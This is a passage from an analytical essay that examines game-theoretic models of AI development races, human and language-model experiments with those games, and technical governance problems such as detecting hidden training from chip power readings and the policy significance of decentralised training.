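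According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. But the body of the paper shows that when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability, as in the table's first row (42% against 56%). A distiller who relied on the abstract might advise a government that publishing developers' progress is always harmful, which is not true even within the model.

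Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every case in the table. When every team's capability is known, this happens because the leading team's average lead over the second shrinks, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth of μ with five.

The one exception is when μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five then lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when there are five. If each team also knew the others' capabilities, the same change would raise the chance from 10% to 22%. Few people would guess from a verbal description of the race that the effect of adding teams can depend on what the teams know.

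### What the result depends on

In the model, teams trade safety against speed at a fixed rate, only the winner's precautions matter, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Nobody has measured capability or enmity on these scales, so the 60% is not a forecast about any real company.

The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once. In a LessWrong discussion headed *ai arms race*, one reader objected that a real laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe their current work was dangerous. The reader therefore doubted that teams are safer when they don't know their own capability. A team that learned it was close to success might slow down, which the model does not allow. Another reader pointed out that nothing in the equations is specific to AI. The equations would describe a race to build a superweapon just as well, and Armstrong and colleagues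 say that the model applies to other technologies.

The results on information depend most on the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins. A developer that is behind and knows the gap then knows exactly how much safety it must give up to be sure of winning. If luck also played a part, giving up the same amount of safety would only somewhat improve its chances. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certainty of winning with a probability and found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

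The mathematics a reader needs varies a lot between parts of the model. The formula s = d/e takes three lines of algebra. Checking the table takes integration and some probability theory, in particular the distribution of the gap between the two highest of several random numbers. When each team knows only its own capability, its best choice depends on how its rivals' choices vary with theirs. With two teams, this leads to a differential equation:

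es = c(1 − s′)

Here s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A reader can check that s = c/(1 + e) is a solution by substituting it into the equation, but setting up the equation is harder.

Some extensions are easy. Bova and colleagues added a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits, and showed that this affects the teams' choices exactly as lower enmity would, so the original formula still applies. Adding luck is much harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues had to solve for equilibria among players with incomplete information, and their article is 29 pages long, compared with eight for the original.

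### Developers who copy success

The teams in that model calculate their best choice perfectly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race against each other in pairs. Each developer follows one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. From time to time a developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other has earned, the more likely the developer is to copy the other's strategy.

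In this model, developers race to complete W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and finishes in W rounds, while an unsafe developer is s times as fast and finishes in W/s rounds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize, B, and developers who finish together share it. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p.

Developers also earn money from sales in each round, and safe ones pay for precautions. These amounts hardly matter if the prize is large and can be won soon. In one of the paper's main examples, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round. Sales bring in only 4 per round and precautions cost 1, so the derivation can leave both out.

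The model counts earnings per round. Two safe developers share the prize over W rounds, so each earns B/2W per round. If that amount is called 1, the other payoffs are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe developer takes the whole prize and the safe one gets nothing. The unsafe developer earns twice what it would by sharing the prize, and finishing sooner multiplies its earnings per round by s. It keeps these earnings with probability 1 − p. Two unsafe developers share the prize, so each earns half as much as an unsafe developer racing a safe one.

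### Two thresholds for risk

Developers as a group do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s

Copying, however, depends on who earns more in a mixed population. If half the developers are safe, a safe one earns 1 in half its races and 0 in the other half, for an average of 1/2. An unsafe one averages half of 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which is 3s(1 − p)/2. Safe developers earn more when

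1 > 3s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 1 − 1/1.5 = 33% and 1 − 1/4.5 = 78%.

| Risk of losing everything (p) | Earnings if all are safe | Earnings if all are unsafe | Safe developer in an even mix | Unsafe developer in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

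At a risk of 90%, developers become safe without any regulation. At 60%, they would all earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe developers beat safe ones and the others copy them. Enforcing safety then raises earnings from 0.6 to 1. At 20%, the group earns more when development is unsafe, so enforcing safety would lower everyone's earnings from 1.2 to 1. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk is between the two thresholds, but can be harmful below the lower one.

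In the simulation, a developer occasionally tries the other strategy at random. One unsafe newcomer is more likely to convert 99 safe developers than the reverse if the unsafe strategy earns more on average across every possible mix, from one unsafe developer to 99. The difference in earnings changes linearly with the mix, so its average equals its value when half the developers are safe. Earnings in an even mix therefore decide what the whole population ends up doing.

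Under these payoffs, the range of risk between 33% and 78% contains two situations. If a share x of developers are safe, a safe one earns x and an unsafe one earns s(1 − p)(1 + x). At a risk of 60%, the unsafe developer earns more whatever x is, so a regulator would have to enforce safety permanently. At 75%, the two earn the same when x = 0.6. If more than 60% of developers are already safe, copying favours safety, and a regulator who got the population past that point could relax enforcement for a while. This second situation begins at a risk of 67%, where a lone unsafe developer no longer earns more than its safe rivals.

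### More developers, and developers who retaliate

With more than two developers in each race, the lower threshold stays the same but the upper one rises. With five developers, the upper threshold is 94% instead of 78%, so regulation helps across a much wider range. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

Han and colleagues also tested developers who begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. Such strategies often sustain cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly, because they punish cheating, but they hardly help in this race. A developer who loses ground in the first round and only then becomes unsafe never catches up, so it gets none of the prize.

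The results change if the prize is so distant that sales and costs matter more than the prize. Suppose sales are 4, the cost of safety is 1 and nobody detects unsafe work. Two safe developers then each earn 2 − 1 = 1 per round, and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − p), so developers as a group earn more by being safe only if the risk is above 50%. But copying favours the retaliating developers over unsafe ones once the risk is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers would be safe even though they would all earn more by being unsafe, and Han and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage risk-taking in that range.

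This advice depends on a single entry in the model's payoffs, which a policy adviser who read only the conclusions would miss. A retaliating developer who faces an unsafe rival works unsafely in every round except the first, yet the payoffs give it no risk of losing its earnings. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold would also be 50%, and the range in which governments should encourage risk would disappear. The paper's supplement reports a similar result when a setback hits both developers equally. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on rewards and punishments, links the risk to the winning team's conduct, which may be why a losing developer escapes it.

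### The value of finishing sooner

The finding that enforcing safety can lower total earnings depends on counting earnings per round, which rewards a fast developer as if it could immediately start another, equally valuable race. If there is only one prize to win, it makes more sense to count the total. Two safe developers then get half the prize each, and two unsafe ones each get half the prize multiplied by 1 − p. The group is therefore better off safe at any risk above zero, and the speed of unsafe developers affects only who wins. Regulation would help at any risk from just above zero to 67%, instead of from 33% to 78%.

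The truth may be in between, since people do benefit from getting a useful technology earlier. Suppose a safe race takes ten years and an unsafe one six years and eight months. If people value a benefit 5% less for each year they wait, finishing early makes the prize worth about 1.18 times as much, not 1.5 times. Replacing s with 1.18 gives thresholds of 15% and 72%. Anyone who can calculate compound interest could make this change, but only after recognising that the speed term needed changing.

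The model also counts only what developers earn. Suppose that each disaster costs people outside the race nine times as much as the developer loses. Safety is then better for society as a whole when

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + 9)

For s = 1.5, this lowers the first threshold from 33% to about 3%. The second stays at 78%, because developers do not bear the extra harm and so have no reason to behave differently. Regulation would then be worthwhile for almost any serious risk. Han and colleagues found that neither threshold changed when setbacks spread to the other developers in a race and the prize was close, but that finding does not cover harm to the public.

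Checking the two thresholds takes only fractions and averages. Checking that copying leads the population to the outcome predicted from the even mix requires Markov chains, which describe systems that move at random from one state to another. Adding a third strategy or larger groups usually also requires a computer simulation and someone who can tell whether a surprising result comes from the race or from the simulation's settings.

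Mathematics cannot establish whether people in a race behave like the simulated developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a version of this game. The volunteers' choices depended more on their position in the race and their rival's last move than on the level of risk.

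## What race models add to policy, and where they mislead

If race theory has a high technical ceiling, more mathematical skill should keep producing advice that a less skilled analyst would miss. The two basic models partly meet this standard. It took some algebra to show that regulation may help only when risk falls between two levels, though no mathematics is needed to see that competition tempts developers to cut corners. Researchers have since added luck, secrecy, networks, penalties and shared disasters to the models, and have run races with people and language models as participants. Some of these additions improved the advice, while others reversed it by changing a single assumption.

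### Secrets, hostility and bargains

A government might want to know whether rival developers should publish their progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues built two opposing effects of publication into their model of races partly decided by luck. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win.

The original race model shows how large these effects can be. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42% when teams that knew only their own capability publish it. But publication also raises the chance of a race with a disaster risk above 80% from 9% to 19%, because any lead below 0.1 now produces such a race. A government that wanted to reduce the average risk would favour publication, but one that mainly wanted to avoid the most dangerous races might not.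 An analyst could have described both effects without the model, but could not have worked out which was larger.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a new technology before learning how to reduce its risks. In the model, a state that is behind uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is capable and the rivals are very hostile to each other. A careful analyst might have reached this conclusion without equations, but the usual warning that whoever is behind will cut corners leaves out both conditions.

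*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares what it has learned about others in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. One plausible reason is that a country close behind hopes to win, while a leader far ahead has little to fear and so little reason to share. Someone reasoning without a formal model would probably have expected a deal to become steadily easier or steadily harder as the gap grows.

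### Copying the largest developer

The original simulations in which developers copy whoever earns more assumed that each developer was equally likely to meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed up to about a thousand developers on networks, where each raced only against its neighbours. Giving every developer four neighbours, as on a square grid, changed almost nothing. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe development fell under nearly all the conditions tested.

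For example, suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60% chance of losing everything. In the copying model's simplified payoffs, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one.

A large unsafe developer earns 12 in ten races with safe neighbours. Its neighbours take part in only two races each, so they earn much less and copy it. Once they are all unsafe, its earnings fall to 6. A large safe developer still earns 10 after its neighbours copy it. If the two large developers then compare results, the unsafe one is likely to copy the safe one.

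Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by targeting a minority of its members. Their finding that inequality between firms can make a race safer is a real gain from modelling, because few people would expect it. But the finding holds only if developers compare total earnings. If they compared earnings per race, a large developer would no longer look more successful just because it took part in more races. There are also few leading AI companies, and nobody has shown that they imitate one another in this way.

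### Penalties that leave the cheat in front

Regulators can also try to change how fast individual developers move. In their follow-up on rewards and punishments, Han and colleagues compared penalties that slow unsafe developers with rewards that speed up safe ones. They found that penalties could hold back useful innovation through over-regulation, a problem that rewards avoided in several scenarios.

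The simplified payoffs also show that a moderate penalty can be nearly useless. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, copying favours safety only if the risk is above 78%. If a regulator imposes delays that cut this to 1.1 times, the threshold falls only to 70%, because the unsafe developer still finishes first and takes the whole prize. If the regulator removes the speed advantage entirely, the two finish together and share the prize. Safe development then has the higher payoff at any risk above zero, leaving aside the cost of precautions.

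Most of the benefit comes from the final small reduction in speed, so an official who expected half the penalty to do half the good would overestimate its effect. The sudden jump in benefit depends on the winner taking everything. If customers bought from both companies, each reduction in speed would help a little.

### A disaster that both sides share

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more alarming conclusion, that a worse potential disaster does nothing to deter two rivals who are already racing. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the model has five main quantities:

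- V is the value of a system that works safely.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it works safely, which rises with research time.
- D is the loss that each country suffers if it does not.
- S is the share of V that goes to the country that comes second.

The expected payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both countries. When a country compares the two payoffs, the term cancels out. Deploying first is better than coming second if

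V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear. A country that asked only whether deployment was worthwhile in itself would need a higher value:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, each country expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of working safely, and the loser gets nothing:

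| Deployment pays if V is above | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid coming second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| For the deploying country's own gain | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| For both countries together | 62.5 | 512.5 |

If V is 25 and D is 100, deploying first gives 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and coming second gives −20. Making the disaster ten times as bad does not change the first threshold, but it makes the suicide region ten times as wide.

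Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to require collateral that a country forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To raise the first threshold to the level that is best for both countries, the collateral would have to be twice D, or 200 in the example. The factor is two because only two countries are counted as victims, and with ten equally exposed countries it would be ten. Tan accepts that no one could post collateral worth twice the harm of a global catastrophe and presents the rule as a direction to move in. The second remedy is for the countries to agree to share the prize, with 40% going to the loser.

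The paper uses a method from finance in which V moves at random over time, like a share price. This is the most advanced mathematics in the model, but as Tan points out, none of the thresholds depends on it. School algebra is enough to derive them and to find a mistake in the May 2026 draft, which gives a condition for the suicide region that includes V, although neither threshold includes V. The paper's own formulas imply that the region exists whenever D is greater than SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), so if the loser gets nothing, any shared disaster is enough to create the region.

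### What each side expects of the other

Tan's payoff for coming second assumes that the rival deploys. If neither country deploys, neither suffers a disaster and both get zero, which in the example is better than the −10 from going first. So a country that trusted its rival to wait would wait too.

Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if this country does not. With nothing for the loser, deploying is better than waiting if

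πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

With V at 25 and D at 100, this becomes 10 > 20(1 − q), so a country deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to deploy. If D is 1,000, it deploys only if it is more than 95% sure that its rival will. The size of the disaster now matters a great deal, and it drops out of the inequality only when q is exactly 1.

A 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion: mutual restraint can be stable once the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race in which the rival's acceleration is the default. The inequality above covers both cases. When the loser gets nothing, the suicide region is exactly the range in which each country would deploy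 if it was certain the other would, but hold back if it trusted the other to wait.

This changes the advice about limited disasters that reveal the danger, which Tan calls warning shots. He predicts that they will not slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability. But if a warning shot convinced both countries that D was 1,000 instead of 100, each would need to be 95% sure, rather than 50%, that its rival intended to deploy before deploying itself. Whether that would stop them depends on how suspicious they are, which is a question for diplomats and intelligence analysts.

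Tan's model also has a case where fear speeds up the race. Suppose a country gives its own system an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's only 70%. Going first then seems to prevent some disasters, and with D at 100 the lowest value at which the country would deploy falls from 12.5 to zero. The worse the disaster, the stronger this reason for going first. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Conversely, a country that believed its rival was more careful would have more reason to let it win. Credible evidence about a rival's safety work is therefore valuable, which someone who looked only at the main result would miss.

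### People play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han had volunteers play an online race game for small sums of money. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

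Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its points. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum probability (10%, 60% or 90%).

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, but among the 338 people in the main analysis, the average rate of unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

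In the 10% group the unsafe rate was 64%, about a third of a standard deviation higher. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other differences, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

The weak response to risk is less surprising given the payoffs. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe throughout earns 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 unless there is a setback, the risk of which is only a ninth of the maximum. Expected earnings are then about 109 if the maximum is 10%, 103 if it is 60% and 99 if it is 90%. Raising the maximum ninefold therefore lowers expected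 earnings by only about 10 points, leaving them well above the 59 from playing safe. The experiment provides little evidence of how people would react if the first unsafe choice were already very dangerous.

The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* overstates the paper's evidence. The researchers looked at position in the race only after their planned tests had failed. Being behind was significantly associated with unsafe choices in only one of four analyses, and only when both players had just played safe. In that analysis, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to 57%. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated association was reversed.

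A rival's last move was a better predictor. Suppose a player has just played safe and has an even chance of playing unsafe next. If the rival has just played unsafe, that chance rises to about 65% in the researchers' fullest analyses. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, it rises to only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal.

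The experiment is also a test of theory. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report what an evolutionary model of the same game predicts at its main setting, where players usually copy whoever earns more:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

An official who relied on the prediction would expect nearly everyone to act safely once the private risk was high enough. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the broad pattern of the results only by making imitation in the model much noisier, and they chose that setting after seeing the data. The experiment was an imperfect test of the theory, which describes where a population ends up after many rounds of copying, because the volunteers played a single race. AI companies may have more opportunity than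 the volunteers to learn from one another, but they will not get to repeat the most important race many times.

### Language models play the race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the volunteers. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

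Claude Opus 5 and the volunteers had similar averages but behaved differently. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. The volunteers used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fit one of just two. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. This is much closer to what a simple theory would predict than anything the volunteers did.

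The researchers told some models how willing the company's head was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the volunteers, measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how they played.

A model may make a correct-looking move without having followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding of the game on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. How well the seven models understood the game is still unknown.

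A think tank might cheaply simulate an AI race with language models and present the results to a minister. Its choice of model, or one extra sentence in the instructions, could determine whether it reports that developers are naturally cautious or naturally reckless. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and do not offer the models as substitutes for people.

### Numbers that nobody can measure

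Most of the quantities in race models have no agreed measurement. In Tan's model, a government could estimate the cost of deployment, but no existing test could establish whether a system more capable than any yet built had an 80% or a 90% chance of working safely. That small difference can change the model's result. With V at 25 and D at 100, an 80% chance of safety puts the countries in the suicide region, while at 90% deploying first has an expected payoff of 2.5 and they are outside it.

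The assumption of two identical players is also unrealistic. Tan argues that the disaster term still cancels with more players, which follows if the disaster hits all of them equally whoever causes it. But he leaves unequal exposure to later work. A country with little to lose would weigh the same risk differently from one with a great deal to lose if either thought waiting might prevent a disaster.

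Another objection is that race models encourage the behaviour they describe. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on the danger that talk of a race will undermine cooperation. The inequality with q shows how this could happen. With D at 100, a country that thinks its rival is 40% likely to deploy will wait. If speeches about an unavoidable race raise that estimate to 60%, the same country will deploy, although nothing about the technology has changed. A paper that treats the rival's deployment as certain could add to the problem if officials mistook its assumption for a finding.

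The employers interviewed about hiring in AI governance similarly warned against strong claims based on a single game theory model. For example, an adviser who had read only Tan's paper or only the RAND model would tell a minister either that a greater shared danger makes restraint possible or that it makes no difference, depending on which they had read.

The best reply to these objections is that officials already rely on models of a race, usually without writing them down. Someone who says "if we don't build it, they will" is assuming that q is close to 1. Equations make the assumption visible, so that others can ask for evidence. They also show which facts would change the advice. Comparing the models helps with this, because some conclusions hold in more than one of them:

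| Policy question | What the models imply | Fact that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Would sharing the prize reduce the danger? | Yes in Tan, and in Bova and colleagues' version of the original model | Whether the loser would believe the winner's promise |
| Should rivals know each other's progress? | It depends; Tan expects calm early in the race and a sprint near the end | How much a small lead affects who wins |
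| Would a worse shared disaster deter them? | Only if each thinks the other might wait | What each side believes about the other |
| Do more competitors make the race riskier? | Usually, with exceptions | What each developer knows about the others |

The models' agreement on sharing the prize is encouraging, but they are related and assume that the prize drives the race, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

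### Insight and influence

Advanced technical skill can add a fair amount of insight. A good modeller can find that a bargain works only at middling distances, or that information helps until a small lead becomes decisive, and can check whether the result holds under different assumptions. Few generalists could do this. But more difficult mathematics did not reliably produce better advice. The random process in Tan's paper contributed nothing to the thresholds, while adding one probability and a line of algebra changed the conclusion from "the size of the disaster does not matter" to "it matters unless you are certain of your rival". The scarce skill is noticing what a model has left out, which takes some training in game theory and a good deal of knowledge about how governments and companies behave.

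Technical depth probably stops adding influence at a much lower level. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe four years of running *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about possible AI futures. They report, from the experience of people who ran 43 sessions, that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These are facilitators' impressions of a game whose designers chose the rules, so they are weak evidence about the world. Still, an official can learn the general lesson by playing for an afternoon, without any equations. After that, a more elaborate proof will seldom make the lesson more persuasive. Explaining what the proof depends on may help more, and 80,000 Hours also rates that skill highly.

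There is some evidence that race models reach people who advise governments. Tan presented his model at a seminar at RAND, a research organisation that works for the American government, and mentions a version written for policy readers. Neither fact shows that a government or company changed a decision because of the model. Better evidence would be a draft rule that officials rewrote after seeing a model, or minutes in which they cited one as their reason for a decision. Without such evidence, the case for funding more race theory has to rest on its insights. A funder who wants it to affect policy should also pay for someone to take the results to officials and record what the officials do with them.

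## Specialists, translators and generalists

Few people could solve a race model, explain the result to a minister and then draft a rule based on it. An institution doesn't need such a person if it divides the work among people who understand enough of each other's fields. The division is most complicated for technical work, where a single problem can require several kinds of specialist.

### Twenty-four kinds of technical problem

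Reuel and colleagues sort technical AI governance into a grid. One side lists four things a policy can target: data, compute, models and their algorithms, and deployment. The other lists six capacities that a government or an outside auditor might want.

| Capacity | Meaning | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding out what a system can do and what effects it has | Making sure a test measures what its designers think it measures |
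| Access | Letting outsiders study a system safely | Letting an auditor examine a model without copying its weights |
| Verification | Checking whether a claim is true | Confirming that a developer used the training data it declared |
| Security | Protecting systems and data | Stopping users from extracting personal data from a model |
| Operationalisation | Turning a policy goal into a specification | Deciding which computations count towards a threshold |
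| Ecosystem monitoring | Following trends across the industry | Learning about harmful incidents that nobody reports publicly |

The grid has 24 cells, and a specialist in one may know little about the others. A cryptographer who can prove which data a developer used has no special insight into whether a hospital's AI system harms patients. An agency that hires a single AI expert could therefore lack expertise in most of the cells.

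### Telling training from inference

A regulator who suspects a company of secretly training a large model has to find out what the company's chips are doing. Recording every calculation would expose the company's secrets, so researchers look for outward signs, such as how much power a chip draws. Reuel and colleagues' 2024 position paper named this as a problem that needed more research.

Training and inference both begin with a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Only training continues with a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, and an optimiser update, which adjusts them. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so it also uses more energy.

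Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Their detector sorted the chip's work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, which makes the current quieter because it spends most of its time moving data in memory.

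The probe exists because the chip's own readings pass through software that the operator controls. An inspector can own the probe, but installing it requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Both teams also found that detection can get worse when an operator disguises the work.

No single specialist covers all this. A machine learning engineer knows that the optimiser update happens and how it affects memory. An electrical engineer chooses the probe and separates the signal from the noise. A security specialist works out how an operator might tamper with the readings, and a diplomat has to persuade a government to let foreign inspectors attach equipment to its most valuable computers.

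Someone also has to know enough statistics to interpret the results. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9% of training runs and falsely flagged 3.1% of other runs. About 62% of their runs were training, so nearly all of the alarms were correct. If a regulator monitored 1,000 jobs and only 20 were training, the detector would flag about 20 training jobs and 30 others. Watching each job for longer would not help much if the errors come from programs that resemble training throughout. The detector was about as accurate with 5 seconds of data as with 30.

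Because the detector gives a probability, somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger an inspection. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would tolerate more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers. Engineers can calculate how many false alarms each threshold would produce, but choosing one is a political decision about who should bear the harm from mistakes.

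### The rules that depend on it

The government would have needed such a detector to catch developers who did not file the reports required by Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds but would not restrict inference. That agreement would be unenforceable without a way to distinguish training from inference.

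A rough check needs much less expertise. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies could do one with data they already hold for billing. A customer who rents many chips joined by a fast network is more likely to be training a large model than one who rents the same chips separately. An official could understand and explain that check after an afternoon's reading, and use it to decide where to send the specialists.

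Even the word "training" needs a technical definition. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which builds on Gargiulo and Kulp's work, counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser step. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but a developer might train a model with 405 billion parameters on 16 million tokens per step, using 16,000 H100 chips at 40% of full speed. Each step would then take 3.9 × 10^19 operations, or about six seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update. A longer recording would fix this, but a lawyer who copied the definition into a treaty would probably not notice the problem.

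*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as developers get more ability out of inference and fine-tuning, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing the computing power used in inference. Engineers could spend years perfecting a way to detect a distinction that policymakers no longer want to use, so someone has to keep checking that the specialists' problem still matters.

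### Questions that cannot go to a contractor

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* suggests that contractors or prize competitors could solve the standard, clearly stated problems, even if they have little interest in governance. For example, a government agency could commission a detector that uses the nine chip readings, then test it on workloads the contractor has never seen.

Writing a contract for the question "How good will decentralised training get?" would be much harder. The answer matters because many proposed rules assume that a large model has to be trained in a few big data centres, which are easy to find. But the question has no agreed meaning. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that policy discussions often confuse two arrangements. In distributed training, one company uses several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.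 In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator. A government can fine the company in the first case, but in the second it may find nobody it can order to stop.

Both arrangements depend on the same technical advance. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups combine their results from time to time. Newer methods reduce the communication this requires, often by a factor of as much as 500. In one training run over the internet, the groups combined results only once every 38 minutes. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters this way. These models did worse than others of similar size. Their developers had mostly been trying to show that the method could work, so Kryś and colleagues could not say how much of the gap would remain.

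They also don't know how much computing power volunteers could supply. Folding@Home, a project that used volunteers' computers for biology research, passed 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed it would take about 116 days to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European AI Act. If slow connections and unsuitable chips reduced the useful speed to a tenth, the same work would take more than three years. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the Folding@Home figure directly to AI and leave a proper estimate to later research.

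The uncertainty allows very different readings. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025, emphasises that training across long distances is less efficient, though it is hard to say by how much. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball is more pessimistic about the rules, noting that proposals to make data centres check their customers' identities usually apply only above a certain amount of computation, so they share the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

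Both could be right, because a method that wastes half its computing power is a poor way to compete with the leading companies but might still produce a model that regulators would want to know about. Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips will remain useful, and they expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any improvement the start-ups invent.

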